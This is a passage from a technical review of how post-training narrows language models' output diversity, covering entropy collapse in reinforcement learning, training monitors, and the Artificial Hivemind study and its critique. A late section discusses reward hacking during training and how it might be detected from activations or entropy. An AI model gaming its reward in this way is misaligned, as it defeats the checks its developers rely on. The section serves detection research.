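Think models might give similar answers because they first reason in the same format. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave them an empty reasoning section, which forced them to answer immediately. The drop in accuracy ranged from 8% on instruction following to 32% on the hardest mathematics and programming tasks, but embedding distance hardly changed at any training stage. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights and that users can't undo it by turning off the reasoning.

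The result is convincing for most tasks, but the claim that diversity recovered on none of them is slightly too strong. Embedding distance rose by 0.046 on stories, about 14% of what training had removed, and by 0.025 on instruction following, 16% of what had been removed there. The models were also never trained with an empty reasoning section, so they may behave differently in this test from a model trained to answer directly.

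The mathematics results show that embedding distance can miss important differences between answers. Without reasoning, the models made more errors, and the NLI score, which tracks contradictions, rose from 0.70 to 0.87 on GSM8K, but embedding distance stayed the same. Two solutions that differ only in a number have nearly identical embeddings, even if one is wrong.

### Fewer errors or fewer good answers?

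Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. To measure how much, Karouzos and colleagues compute one embedding distance over all answers and another over only the correct ones. For example, if training lowered the first by 0.20 and the second by 0.12, they would count 60% of the drop as genuine narrowing, because that share remains when wrong answers are excluded.

The share varied widely between tasks. It was 83% on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow format instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and under 10% on the programming benchmarks MBPP and HumanEval, respectively. This order makes sense, since thousands of different texts can satisfy a format rule, while a short function leaves less room for variation. But embeddings may also miss differences between programs. Karouzos and colleagues also measured code structure, and report that the Think model's correct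 programs were much more alike than those of the base and RL-Zero models. The figures they quote come from different benchmarks (0.53 on HumanEval for Think and 0.89 on MBPP for the others), so the size of the gap is unclear.

Among correct answers alone, the base model had about 1.7 effective outputs and the Think and Instruct models had 1.3 to 1.6 on most tasks. The gap would probably be wider with equal numbers of answers, because the Vendi score tends to rise with the number of outputs and the tuned models had many more correct answers. On GSM8K, around 15 of their 16 answers were correct, compared with 8.5 for the base model.

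### What repeated sampling still gains

Majority voting samples several answers to a question and returns the most common one. With 16 samples, it raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points and the RL-Zero models' by 22 to 26, but Think's by only 0.4. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think's near-identical correct answers. But Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve.

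Variety among correct solutions also can't directly affect the vote, because all correct solutions to one of these problems end in the same number. Voting helps when a model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. As with pass@k, a model that solves each problem in 56% of its attempts gains a lot, while one that always solves the same 56% of problems gains nothing.

Comparing models at equal accuracy is more informative. On algebra problems, one of the RL-Zero models and the Think model without reasoning both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. Diverse solutions may indicate that a model is still trying different approaches, even though voting counts only final answers.

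Voting lowered every tested model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

### Branching factor before and after tuning

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on reasoning questions, news, stories, writing tasks with banned words, and prompts made of random characters. Base models typically had a branching factor two to five times that of their tuned versions. The gap was widest in the first few tokens, where in some cases the branching factor was 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned one. With those values, a three-token opening would have about 1,700 equally likely versions in the base model and fewer than two in the tuned one.

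Yang and colleagues found that tuning mattered more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of information in the prompt. Tuning also made models less sensitive to sampling settings. On science and mathematics questions, switching from the usual stricter settings to temperature 1 without truncation lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter base model from 78.0% to 63.5%, but that of its tuned version only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Tuning reduced this sensitivity less in the 8-billion-parameter model, whose tuned version still fell from 63.0% to 50.5%.

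The branching factor usually declined over the course of an answer in both base and tuned models. When the researchers replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then declined again as the model continued the answer. They conclude that conditioning on its own output is enough to make a model more predictable, and that tuning determines how low the branching factor starts and how fast it drops.

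This seems to conflict with the calibration studies, in which entropy rose during generation. The sampling settings probably explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, which discards the least likely tokens, and Cao and colleagues found that those tokens send a model off course. The tasks also differed. Neither result shows that entropy always rises or always falls over a long text.

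Yang and colleagues also asked whether tuning creates new predictable continuations or steers the model toward ones the base model already has. They generated answers with the base version of Llama-3-70B, but a much smaller tuned model supplied one word whenever the base model's next-token prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. They take this as evidence that a few words in an assistant's style are enough to make a base model's output predictable.

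This result fits the finding by Fortier and colleagues that an assistant's greeting made base models converge on the same metaphors. But it is weaker evidence about style, because the small model could replace the base model's choice at any uncertain point and may have affected content as well as tone. Replacing the least certain choices also removes some uncertainty by design.

In another experiment, which is hard to interpret, they cut off a reasoning model's answers after 25 or 200 tokens, sampled new continuations and found much lower accuracy. They attribute the drop to the model having committed to its original path. But the original continuation was also a random draw from the same model, so new ones should be just as accurate on average if the settings were the same and the researchers did not select the answers. The drop must therefore have a cause other than commitment.

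### Variety within a single answer

A model's answers can also become more alike because each one covers more points. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this change and the removal of unhelpful text explain most of the apparent loss of diversity. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended questions, with five answers to each.

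On the controversial questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, while answers became 11 times longer. The base model usually argued for yes or for no, whereas the chat model usually presented both sides. A user could therefore learn as much from one chat answer as from several base answers.

Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had dropped useful content. For the open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how fully a chat answer covered its content. Chat answers tended to cover the helpful base answers well, and the poorly covered ones tended to be unhelpful. This is fair evidence that ordinary advice and information survived tuning. However, it depends on GPT-4's helpfulness ratings, which may favour the style of a chat assistant over an unusual but valuable answer.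 The study also left out programming, summarisation and document rewriting, and this part of it tested only one pair of models.

They also put a few examples of good answers in the base model's prompt, without changing its weights. On the controversial questions, this raised the overlap from 0.17 to 0.23, about a third of the increase seen in the chat model. On the open-ended questions, it raised the overlap from 0.11 to 0.24, over half of the increase to the chat model's 0.34. With better prompts, the base model could write answers that resembled the chat model's about as closely as the chat model's resembled each other. Like Yang and colleagues, they conclude that tuning mostly selects behaviour that the base model already had.

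The Olmo 3 results limit how far this argument extends. On mathematics and format-following tasks, more than half of the loss in diversity remained among correct answers, so removing errors can't explain most of the loss. Nor can a model make up for lost diversity in stories by combining the alternatives in one answer, because a story can't follow five plots at once. And if a model always presents both sides of a question, repeated sampling doesn't show which side it assigns a higher probability.

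### Longer answers and total entropy

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that the branching factor, as an average per token, does not reflect that tuned models often write more. They instead add up the entropy of every step in an answer, including the decision to stop, and average the sum over many answers. They call this average canopy entropy, and it equals the joint entropy of an answer's length and content.

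The study compared base and tuned versions of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four tasks, with 100 answers to each of 100 prompts. The branching factor fell in all 12 comparisons, by between 6% and 82%. Total entropy fell in ten comparisons and rose in the other two, both in story writing. It rose by 29% for Gemma-3-12B and by 2% for Qwen3-8B, though the 2% increase was well within the margin of error.

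Gemma's entropy per token fell from 2.08 to 0.80 nats after tuning, but its total entropy rose from 692 to 892 nats because its stories grew longer. Dividing total entropy by entropy per token gives average lengths of about 330 tokens before tuning and 1,120 after. The rise in total entropy doesn't mean that the tuned model's plots were more varied. A longer text has more places to vary the wording, and total entropy includes all of that variation, even if every story has the same plot.

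Cheng and colleagues also found that longer answers tended to have less entropy per token in base models, and that tuning weakened or reversed this pattern in 11 of 12 comparisons. They interpret this as a sign that long answers from tuned models contain less redundant text. In a regression that controlled for length, task and model family, the slope relating entropy per token to the embedding distance between answers was nearly three times as steep for tuned models. They take this to mean that tuning turns uncertainty into differences of meaning more efficiently.

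The steeper slope for tuned models may have a simpler explanation. Base models have much higher entropy, and beyond some point extra randomness may no longer make their answers more different. If the true relationship flattens in this way, tuned models will show a steeper slope just because their entropy is lower. In the regression, tuned models' answers were also less diverse in meaning at average levels of entropy and length. The paper makes a good case for controlling for length, but its evidence that tuning improves how models convey information is weak, and Cheng and colleagues describe their framework as descriptive rather than causal.

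### Which stage narrows outputs most?

In most comparisons that start from a base model, SFT causes the largest drop. The table adds results from OLMo-2, an earlier generation of the same open family, and from a set of checkpoints by the RLHFlow project. The in-context metric, from Khoriaty and colleagues, is based on how well a second model predicts each response from the others.

| Source | Model | Measure | SFT | DPO |
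|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B | In-context metric, general prompts | −32% | −9% |
| Yang and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B | Branching factor, stories | −42% | −21% |
| Yang and colleagues | OLMo-2 13B | Branching factor, stories | −15% | −26% |
| Yang and colleagues | RLHFlow | Branching factor, stories | −42% | −4% |

In the OLMo-2 7B model, SFT removed the most diversity by two very different metrics. RLVR, the last stage, lowered the in-context metric by only about 1% of the base score. In the 13B model, DPO removed more diversity than SFT. Yang and colleagues suggest that differences in scale and training recipe are responsible, but two models are too few to separate these effects. In the RLHFlow checkpoints, PPO lowered the branching factor by the same amount as DPO, while a version of DPO that repeatedly collected new judgements on the model's latest outputs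 lowered it less.

Studies disagree partly because they start from different checkpoints. Comparisons that begin after SFT, such as those by Kirk and colleagues and by Fortier and colleagues, can't attribute any of the loss of diversity to SFT. Studies that include the base model attribute the effects of both adopting an assistant's format and removing rambling text to the first stage of tuning, whatever method developers use for it.

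The order of stages matters for the same reason. DPO removed only 4 points from Think, which had little diversity left, and 23 from Instruct, which had more. The relative size of the loss also depends on the baseline, since those 23 points are less than a quarter of the base model's diversity but 37% of what Instruct had before DPO. On three mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly raised Think's diversity instead of lowering it.

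Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determines where diversity collapses. Their results are consistent with this, but the released checkpoints can't establish it. Think's SFT data came from fewer teachers than Instruct's and, unlike Instruct's, consisted of reasoning traces. Either difference could affect diversity. Instruct's SFT also started from a model that had already narrowed. Think and Instruct end up with about the same diversity, but this is also hard to interpret because they share the first round of SFT and are not independent examples.

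Stages also differ in the amount of training. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million examples, its DPO about 200,000 pairs and its reinforcement learning about 105,000 prompts. A larger drop after SFT might reflect the amount of training rather than the method. Because developers release one run of each stage, nobody can tell how much the results would vary between runs.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to train copies of one base model on SFT datasets that differ only in the number of teachers, apply the same preference tuning to each copy, and repeat the runs. They would also need to apply preference tuning directly to the base model to see how much it narrows outputs when it comes first. Karouzos and colleagues list direct tests of the training data as future work.

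## Entropy recorded during reinforcement learning runs

Comparing checkpoints shows how much variety a model lost during a stage of training, but not when it lost it or what else changed at the time. Reinforcement learning software can provide a more detailed record by computing token entropy at every step from the samples it trains on. Most published logs come from RLVR on mathematics and code. In most runs without countermeasures, entropy falls steeply in the first few hundred steps. Researchers disagree about whether this drop limits what the model can learn, and the logs are a less reliable warning than they seem.

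### What engineers log

At each step of a typical RLVR run, the model generates several answers to each prompt in a batch, and each answer receives a score. GRPO converts the scores into advantages by subtracting the average score for the prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

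The logged entropy is the average token entropy over these answers. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) calls this entropy the most predictive of five signals worth plotting. The other four are the reward and its spread within each group, the KL divergence from the reference model, the size of the gradient, and the share of outputs that the software can't parse.

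The spread of rewards matters because eight answers with the same score all have an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. This can happen either because the model has settled on one wrong answer or because it has learned the right one. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time will get all eight attempts right 43% of the time.

### Why rewarding success lowers entropy

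Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain the fall with a short derivation. At one position in an answer, suppose an update changes the score of token *i* by a small amount Δz_i. Its probability then changes by approximately

Δp_i ≈ p_i · (Δz_i − average Δz)

where the average weights each token by its probability. Putting this into the entropy formula gives

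ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p, Δz)

with the covariance also weighted by probability. Entropy falls when the tokens whose scores rise most are the ones that were already likely.

To connect this with rewards, Cui and colleagues use a simplified learner that has a separate adjustable score for every token. Ordinary policy-gradient training with learning rate η changes each score by η · p_i · A_i, where A_i is the token's advantage, so

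ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(ln p, p · A)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first leads to a reward of 1, the covariance is 0.081 and entropy falls. If only the third leads to that reward, the covariance is −0.024 and entropy rises, at least until the third token has become common. Penalising an unlikely token that leads to failure also lowers entropy.

Reinforcement learning therefore lowers entropy when the model's likely choices tend to be the right ones. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance started high and declined but stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easy problems than on hard ones. At the first step, it averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

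Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, checked the first formula on 11 training runs with two sizes of Qwen2.5. It gave the right direction for 42 of the 44 entropy changes between neighbouring checkpoints, and its median error in the size of the change was 12.7%. This is good evidence for the approximation, but the formula needs the change in scores between the two checkpoints, so it can explain a change in entropy only after it has happened.

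### A formula for the trade between entropy and reward

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to the relation between entropy *H* and accuracy on test problems, *R*:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. Since exp(*H*) is roughly the branching factor, or the effective number of next tokens, accuracy under this formula rises linearly as that number falls. Accuracy reaches its maximum, *b* − *a*, when entropy is zero. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.8, for example, accuracy is 7% at an entropy of 0.6 nats and 36% at 0.1 nats, and the maximum is 40%.

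The fit covers 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics or code with no entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm left the curve unchanged.

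Cui and colleagues say that the relation may not be universal, since studies with other starting models, or with training data that the current model didn't generate, have seen different patterns. A good fit is also weak evidence that gains in accuracy depend on losing entropy. In these runs accuracy rises and entropy falls before both level off, and a smooth curve with two constants will fit many pairs of that kind. Testing this requires keeping entropy from falling and measuring whether accuracy suffers.

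### Ways to hold entropy up

An entropy bonus is the oldest method, and it is difficult to tune. In Cui and colleagues' runs, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it stable but did not outperform other methods. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses 0.001 for its entropy-bonus baseline, so a method that beats such a baseline may have beaten a very weak bonus. A KL penalty towards the starting model also kept entropy stable in Cui and colleagues' tests but lowered accuracy.

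Clipping limits how far one batch of samples can push a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 1% in a correct answer stops gaining at 1.2%, while a token at 90% never reaches its limit of 108%. The upper limit therefore mostly holds back rare tokens, and raising it to 28%, a change known as Clip-Higher, helps keep entropy up. The lower limit keeps rare tokens in wrong answers from losing too much probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed both effects by removing one limit at a time. Entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one. Part of any logged entropy curve therefore reflects the clipping settings rather than what the model has learned.

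Cui and colleagues propose two methods that act on the few tokens with extreme covariance. Clip-Cov ignores the gradient for a random selection of them, about 0.02% of all tokens. KL-Cov puts a KL penalty on the top 0.02% to 0.2%. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 38.6% to 40.4% and 40.6%, respectively, and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8% to 50.3% and 52.2%. However, Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between the entropy level they imposed and the model's performance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model improves by using up entropy.

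Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, give a simpler account of which tokens affect entropy, based on the sign of each token's advantage. They argue that a model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so reinforcing those tokens sharpens the distribution and penalising them flattens it. A model they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or above ended with an entropy of 0.015, while one trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or below ended with 0.88. Their method adjusts the weight of tokens with positive advantages during training to keep entropy near a chosen target.

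The number of weight updates per batch of samples and the variety of training problems also had large effects on entropy. Entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch and 0.018 with four. Less varied problems generally lowered it, although a model trained on 616 problems did about as well as one trained on 17,000.

### What higher entropy buys

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with many of these methods, using only mathematics problems. The table shows some of their runs. "Average" is the accuracy of a single attempt, estimated from 64 samples, and all scores are percentages.

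| Training | Entropy | Mathematics, average | Mathematics, pass@64 | Coding, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 3.6 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 7.9 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 6.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 7.9 |
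| Reweighted positive tokens | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 6.9 |
| Only advantages of zero or above | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 10.9 |
| Only advantages of zero or below | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 3.6 |

The adaptive bonus directly tests whether a model must lose entropy to improve. It switches on whenever entropy drops below a target, which Jin and colleagues set to the model's entropy before training. After an early dip, entropy returned to about that level and fluctuated around it while accuracy kept improving. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the model scored 34.0%, against 31.4% for ordinary GRPO. That gap is small for one run on 30 problems, but it is enough to show that a model can improve without losing entropy. Cui and colleagues' formula may still describe runs that don't control entropy.

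In the table, entropy varies by a factor of 60, but mathematics accuracy varies by less than four points. Jin and colleagues report rank correlations between entropy and single-attempt accuracy of between −0.15 and 0.42 on the five mathematics benchmarks, −0.89 on coding and 0.63 on following instructions. They describe all of these except coding as relatively weak, though 0.63 is stronger than that suggests. The coding result means that the models with the lowest entropy did best on a task they had not trained on, and nobody has explained why. With pass@64, the correlation was positive on all five mathematics benchmarks and reached 0.59. Entropy is therefore a better indicator of what repeated attempts can find than of how good one attempt will be.

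Yu and colleagues identify a reason why entropy and accuracy can come apart. They trained models with six RLVR methods and found that wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones in all 12 of the models they compared. The logged average mixes the two:

H = (share correct) · H_correct + (share wrong) · H_wrong

Suppose correct answers have an entropy of 0.3 and wrong ones 0.6. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, the average entropy falls from 0.48 to 0.36, even though the entropy of each group stays the same. An engineer who logs only the average can't tell whether it fell because accuracy rose or because the model lost alternative solutions. Logging the two groups separately takes almost no extra work, because the checker has already labelled every answer.

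### Overconfidence

Jin and colleagues also tested whether low entropy goes with poor calibration. They compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect answers. The starting model generally gave higher probability to correct answers. After GRPO, both kinds of answer were more probable and the gap between them was narrower.

They then changed entropy deliberately by varying the coefficient of an entropy bonus. A coefficient of −0.001, which rewards the model for being certain, strengthened both effects. Coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 weakened them, and 0.002 weakened them more. Because the runs differed only in this coefficient, they are better evidence than a correlation would be that lowering entropy makes this model more overconfident.

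Some of the narrowing gap follows from low entropy alone, however. The average surprise of a model's own samples is roughly its entropy per token. If that is 0.02 nats and half the answers are wrong, wrong answers can't be more than 0.04 nats per token more surprising than correct ones. Even with a gap that small, every correct answer could still be less surprising than every wrong one. Jin and colleagues call the effect miscalibration, but they did not compare the model's confidence with how often it was right, which is what calibration means. Their result shows that low entropy brings the probabilities of right and wrong answers closer together, but not whether those probabilities still distinguish the two.

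### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can solve?

In 2025 Yue and colleagues argued that RLVR mainly makes a model quicker to find solutions that its base model could already reach. Trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but base models solved more problems when given many attempts. ProRL, which presented a recipe for much longer runs, replied that with enough training a model learns to solve problems that its base model can't. For runs that exhaust their entropy, Cui and colleagues agreed with Yue's team that there is a ceiling, but they attributed it to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

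Later pass@64 results don't consistently support either side. In Jin and colleagues' ordinary GRPO run with four updates per batch, the trained model solved 17 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, compared with 10 for the starting model, and it also scored higher on AIME 2024 and coding. It scored lower on three easier mathematics benchmarks, including MATH500, where its score fell from 95.6% to 90.8%. With one update per batch, the trained model beat the starting model on all five mathematics benchmarks and on coding, so the number of updates was enough to change which model scored higher on the three easier benchmarks.

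Training on mathematics alone made both models worse at following instructions. Their pass@64 on that task fell from 80.5% to between 70% and 73%, so some correct responses had become harder to find.

Yu and colleagues' results look more favourable to Yue's team. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0% to between 68.6% and 77.2%, but no method improved on the starting model's pass@64 of 94.8%. At 3 billion parameters, four of the six methods improved on the starting model's pass@64, each by less than a percentage point. However, MATH500 is a poor test of the ProRL claim because the 7-billion-parameter starting model already solves about 95% of the problems within 64 attempts, which leaves little room for improvement.

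The same study grouped correct solutions by strategy and found that every trained model kept between 84% and 99.9% of its starting model's effective range of strategies. Models that kept more also tended to have a higher pass@64, though this finding is based on five or six models at each size and one run per method. GTPO, which drove entropy close to zero early on, kept the fewest strategies and had the lowest pass@64 at both sizes, although its single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 was respectable.

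All these scores may include some lucky guesses, and the ranking at 64 attempts may reverse at several hundred. The evidence so far suggests that RLVR can extend the range of hard problems a model solves in the domain it trains on, but that it often reduces coverage elsewhere.

### A monitor in use

Verma recorded entropy while training a search agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by looking up documents. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. According to Verma, the agent's attempts at each question became alike, their rewards stopped differing, and learning stalled while the software kept running normally.

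Verma first added an entropy bonus. In the second and third versions, a small bonus failed to stop entropy from collapsing and a large one made the outputs incoherent. The fourth version used Clip-Higher, which only delayed the collapse. The fifth added Clip-Cov, and entropy oscillated and then settled. Verma initially recorded an equilibrium at 0.73, but by step 750 entropy was drifting down towards 0.64. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another, so this decline did no visible harm.

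Based on this and other runs, Verma recommends intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, a threshold he offers as a starting point for engineers to adjust. He writes that in most failing runs, one of his five signals shows a problem 30 to 100 steps before the failure. This is a practitioner's estimate, and he doesn't report the number of runs or false alarms. His plot of the search agent doesn't provide these counts either, because it interpolates between a few logged values. He also describes a later group of runs in which low entropy was productive, and advises interpreting entropy alongside validation scores.

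Jin and colleagues' full results allow a rough check of the threshold. Of their 19 trained models, nine have a reported entropy below 0.10. These nine averaged 44.3% on mathematics, and the other ten averaged 44.2%. All 19 more than doubled the starting model's score. An engineer who took crossing the threshold as a sign of failure would have stopped nine runs that turned out, on average, as accurate as the rest. The low-entropy group did have a lower pass@64, at 70.8% against 73.6%, so the threshold would have correctly flagged a loss of breadth. Jin and colleagues used a different model and task from Verma's, and a threshold tuned to their setup might do better.

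A lower limit also can't catch failures in which entropy rises, as it did in the runs with large entropy bonuses by Cui and colleagues and by Verma. An upper limit would cause false alarms of its own, because Clip-Higher raised entropy well above its starting level in Jin and colleagues' tests without hurting accuracy much.

Other signals can be clearer than entropy. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs with Clip-Cov, the MATH500 score fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every attempt then scored zero, which left no differences in reward for the model to learn from. Yu and colleagues diagnosed the failure from answer length, format and reward spread. In Verma's experiments with a different reward scheme, the number of searches per question became erratic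 about 15 steps before the reward fell. All four runs in that series failed, so the results cannot show how often the same thing happens in healthy runs.

### Entropy as a warning of reward hacking

No published study appears to measure how early entropy changes before reward hacking begins, or how often the same change occurs without hacking. The large entropy studies are badly suited to this question. Cui and colleagues chose mathematics and code with checkable answers to avoid reward hacking, so their logs contain little or no hacking to predict.

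Research on detecting reward hacking has mostly used signals other than entropy. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) often detects signs of hacking in the network's internal activity before the final output, but the warning comes some tokens earlier in a single answer, not some steps earlier in a training run. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) records token entropy alongside an activation-based hacking score, but it uses entropy to measure the model's uncertainty and the score to detect hacking. *SimHack* (2026) is the most relevant to training runs, because it predicts, before a coding run begins, when hacking will become widespread. It found that models that hacked more often at the start did not necessarily reach that point sooner.

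Verma's catalogue of failures similarly lists falling entropy as the main sign of collapse. His signs of reward hacking are a reward that holds steady or climbs while KL divergence rises, the text degrades, and an independent judge's scores fall.

The covariance formula gives a reason to doubt that low entropy would precede a hack. A model usually discovers a trick as a rare behaviour, and rewarding a rare choice raises entropy, as in the example where only the third token was rewarded. Entropy falls once the trick has become common, so an alarm set for low entropy would tend to go off after the hack had taken over. The drop could also be too small to notice. If a model decides whether to cheat at a single token in a 1,000-token answer, going from an even split to certainty there lowers the average entropy by only 0.0007 nats. The change would be larger if cheating also altered the rest of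 the answer.

False alarms would be common too, because entropy fell steeply in all 11 models that Cui and colleagues trained without countermeasures. If one run in ten ended in hacking and every run set off the alarm, nine alarms in ten would be false. A fair test would be to train many copies of a model on a task with a known loophole and on a repaired version of it, with the alarm rule fixed in advance. The time between the alarm and the start of hacking would be the lead time, and the share of repaired runs that set off the alarm would be the false alarm rate.

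## Surveys of deployed models and comparisons with people

Developers of closed models such as GPT and Claude don't release checkpoints, so outside researchers can only sample answers from the finished models. Surveys based on these samples cover the systems people use, and they allow a comparison with human answers, which most checkpoint studies lack. The best-known survey collected no human answers, which is partly why it has drawn a detailed critique.

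### The Artificial Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from logs of real conversations with GPT-4. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models, sampled 50 answers from each, and compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

In 79% of cases, answers from one model to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled the answers of 25 models to each prompt and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average. In their most striking example, they reported that answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

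Jiang and colleagues describe this convergence as a long-term safety risk. If billions of people rely on similar models for creative work, they may keep encountering the same ideas and their own thinking may narrow. Dominant expressions, which are often Western, could crowd out other traditions. They also warn developers that mixing training data from several models may add less variety than expected. They acknowledge that their study doesn't identify the cause of the convergence.

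Jiang and colleagues also suggest that reward models may be a cause, because they give different scores to answers that people like equally, so training favours one of them. They had 25 people rate each answer in a set, and found that reward models and language model judges agreed less with the average human rating when the answers were of similar quality. The explanation is plausible, but this drop in agreement is weak evidence for it, because correlations fall when the range of ratings narrows, even if the judge is no less accurate.

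### Similar compared with what?

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a null, the similarity expected if models had not converged. The original study compared its results with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11, but any two answers on the same topic will be more similar than that, whoever wrote them.

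Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter null from pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt but express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find these pairs in the original study's data, they used a language model to label the main idea of each answer for 15 prompts and, separately, a clustering algorithm to group the answers' embeddings for 50 prompts. The median similarity was 0.70 for pairs found with the language model's labels and 0.72 for pairs found by clustering. Similarity exceeded 0.8, the threshold for convergence, in 20% of the pairs found with the labels and 32% of those found by clustering.

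Some of the effect remains under the stricter null. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase diversity, two to three times the rate under that null. If every pair with a shared idea scores above 0.8, between 43% and 52% of the pairs would have to share an idea to bring the total up to 61.2%. The share would be higher if some of those pairs scored below 0.8. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the figures come from different sets of prompts and models.

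The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is also hard to interpret. It would be 1 if every model had its own distinct answers, and about 22 if the answers didn't depend on which model wrote them. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 different people.

This missing human baseline is the most serious gap, because the safety claim is that models' outputs are narrower than the human expression they replace. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that often makes the same comparison may just reflect human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

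### One dominant metaphor

The data do not support the claim of two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a thief in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other images appeared less often. The shares total more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors. In the original study's own data, from 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2% of answers, the thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%.

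This correction makes the answers look more concentrated, since one dominant metaphor is narrower than two equal clusters. The long tail also depends heavily on answers containing a list of metaphors, which came from only five of the 15 models. Of the 37 images identified, 26 never appeared in an answer with a single metaphor. Among the 617 single-metaphor answers, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number of images was 1.86. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute the concentration, but they point out that time is a favourable example because it had the least variety within models of the 12 topics they tested.

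Jiang and colleagues released a revision of their paper in October 2026, after the critique. It treats the unrelated prompts only as a reference point and presents changes to training as one remedy among several. However, it still describes a secondary cluster around the weaver and warns of long-term safety risks. The revision does not cite the critique, so it is unclear whether any of the changes respond to it.

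### What a different prompt can change

The original version concluded that developers need to fix the problem in training. Its evidence was that most of the similarity remained under min-p sampling, which removes tokens that are unlikely relative to the most likely one. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence that other remedies would fail, especially since human evaluations by min-p's developers don't show that it increases diversity.

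They then tested five other wordings of the request on the same 12 topics and 15 models. In one, they asked for a metaphor that avoids clichés. In another, they told the model to act as a poet known for startling images, and in a third, to consider what most language models would write and do something else. All five wordings increased the spread of the embeddings on most measures. The poet prompt raised the effective number of dimensions the answers occupied from 13.8 to 44.8.

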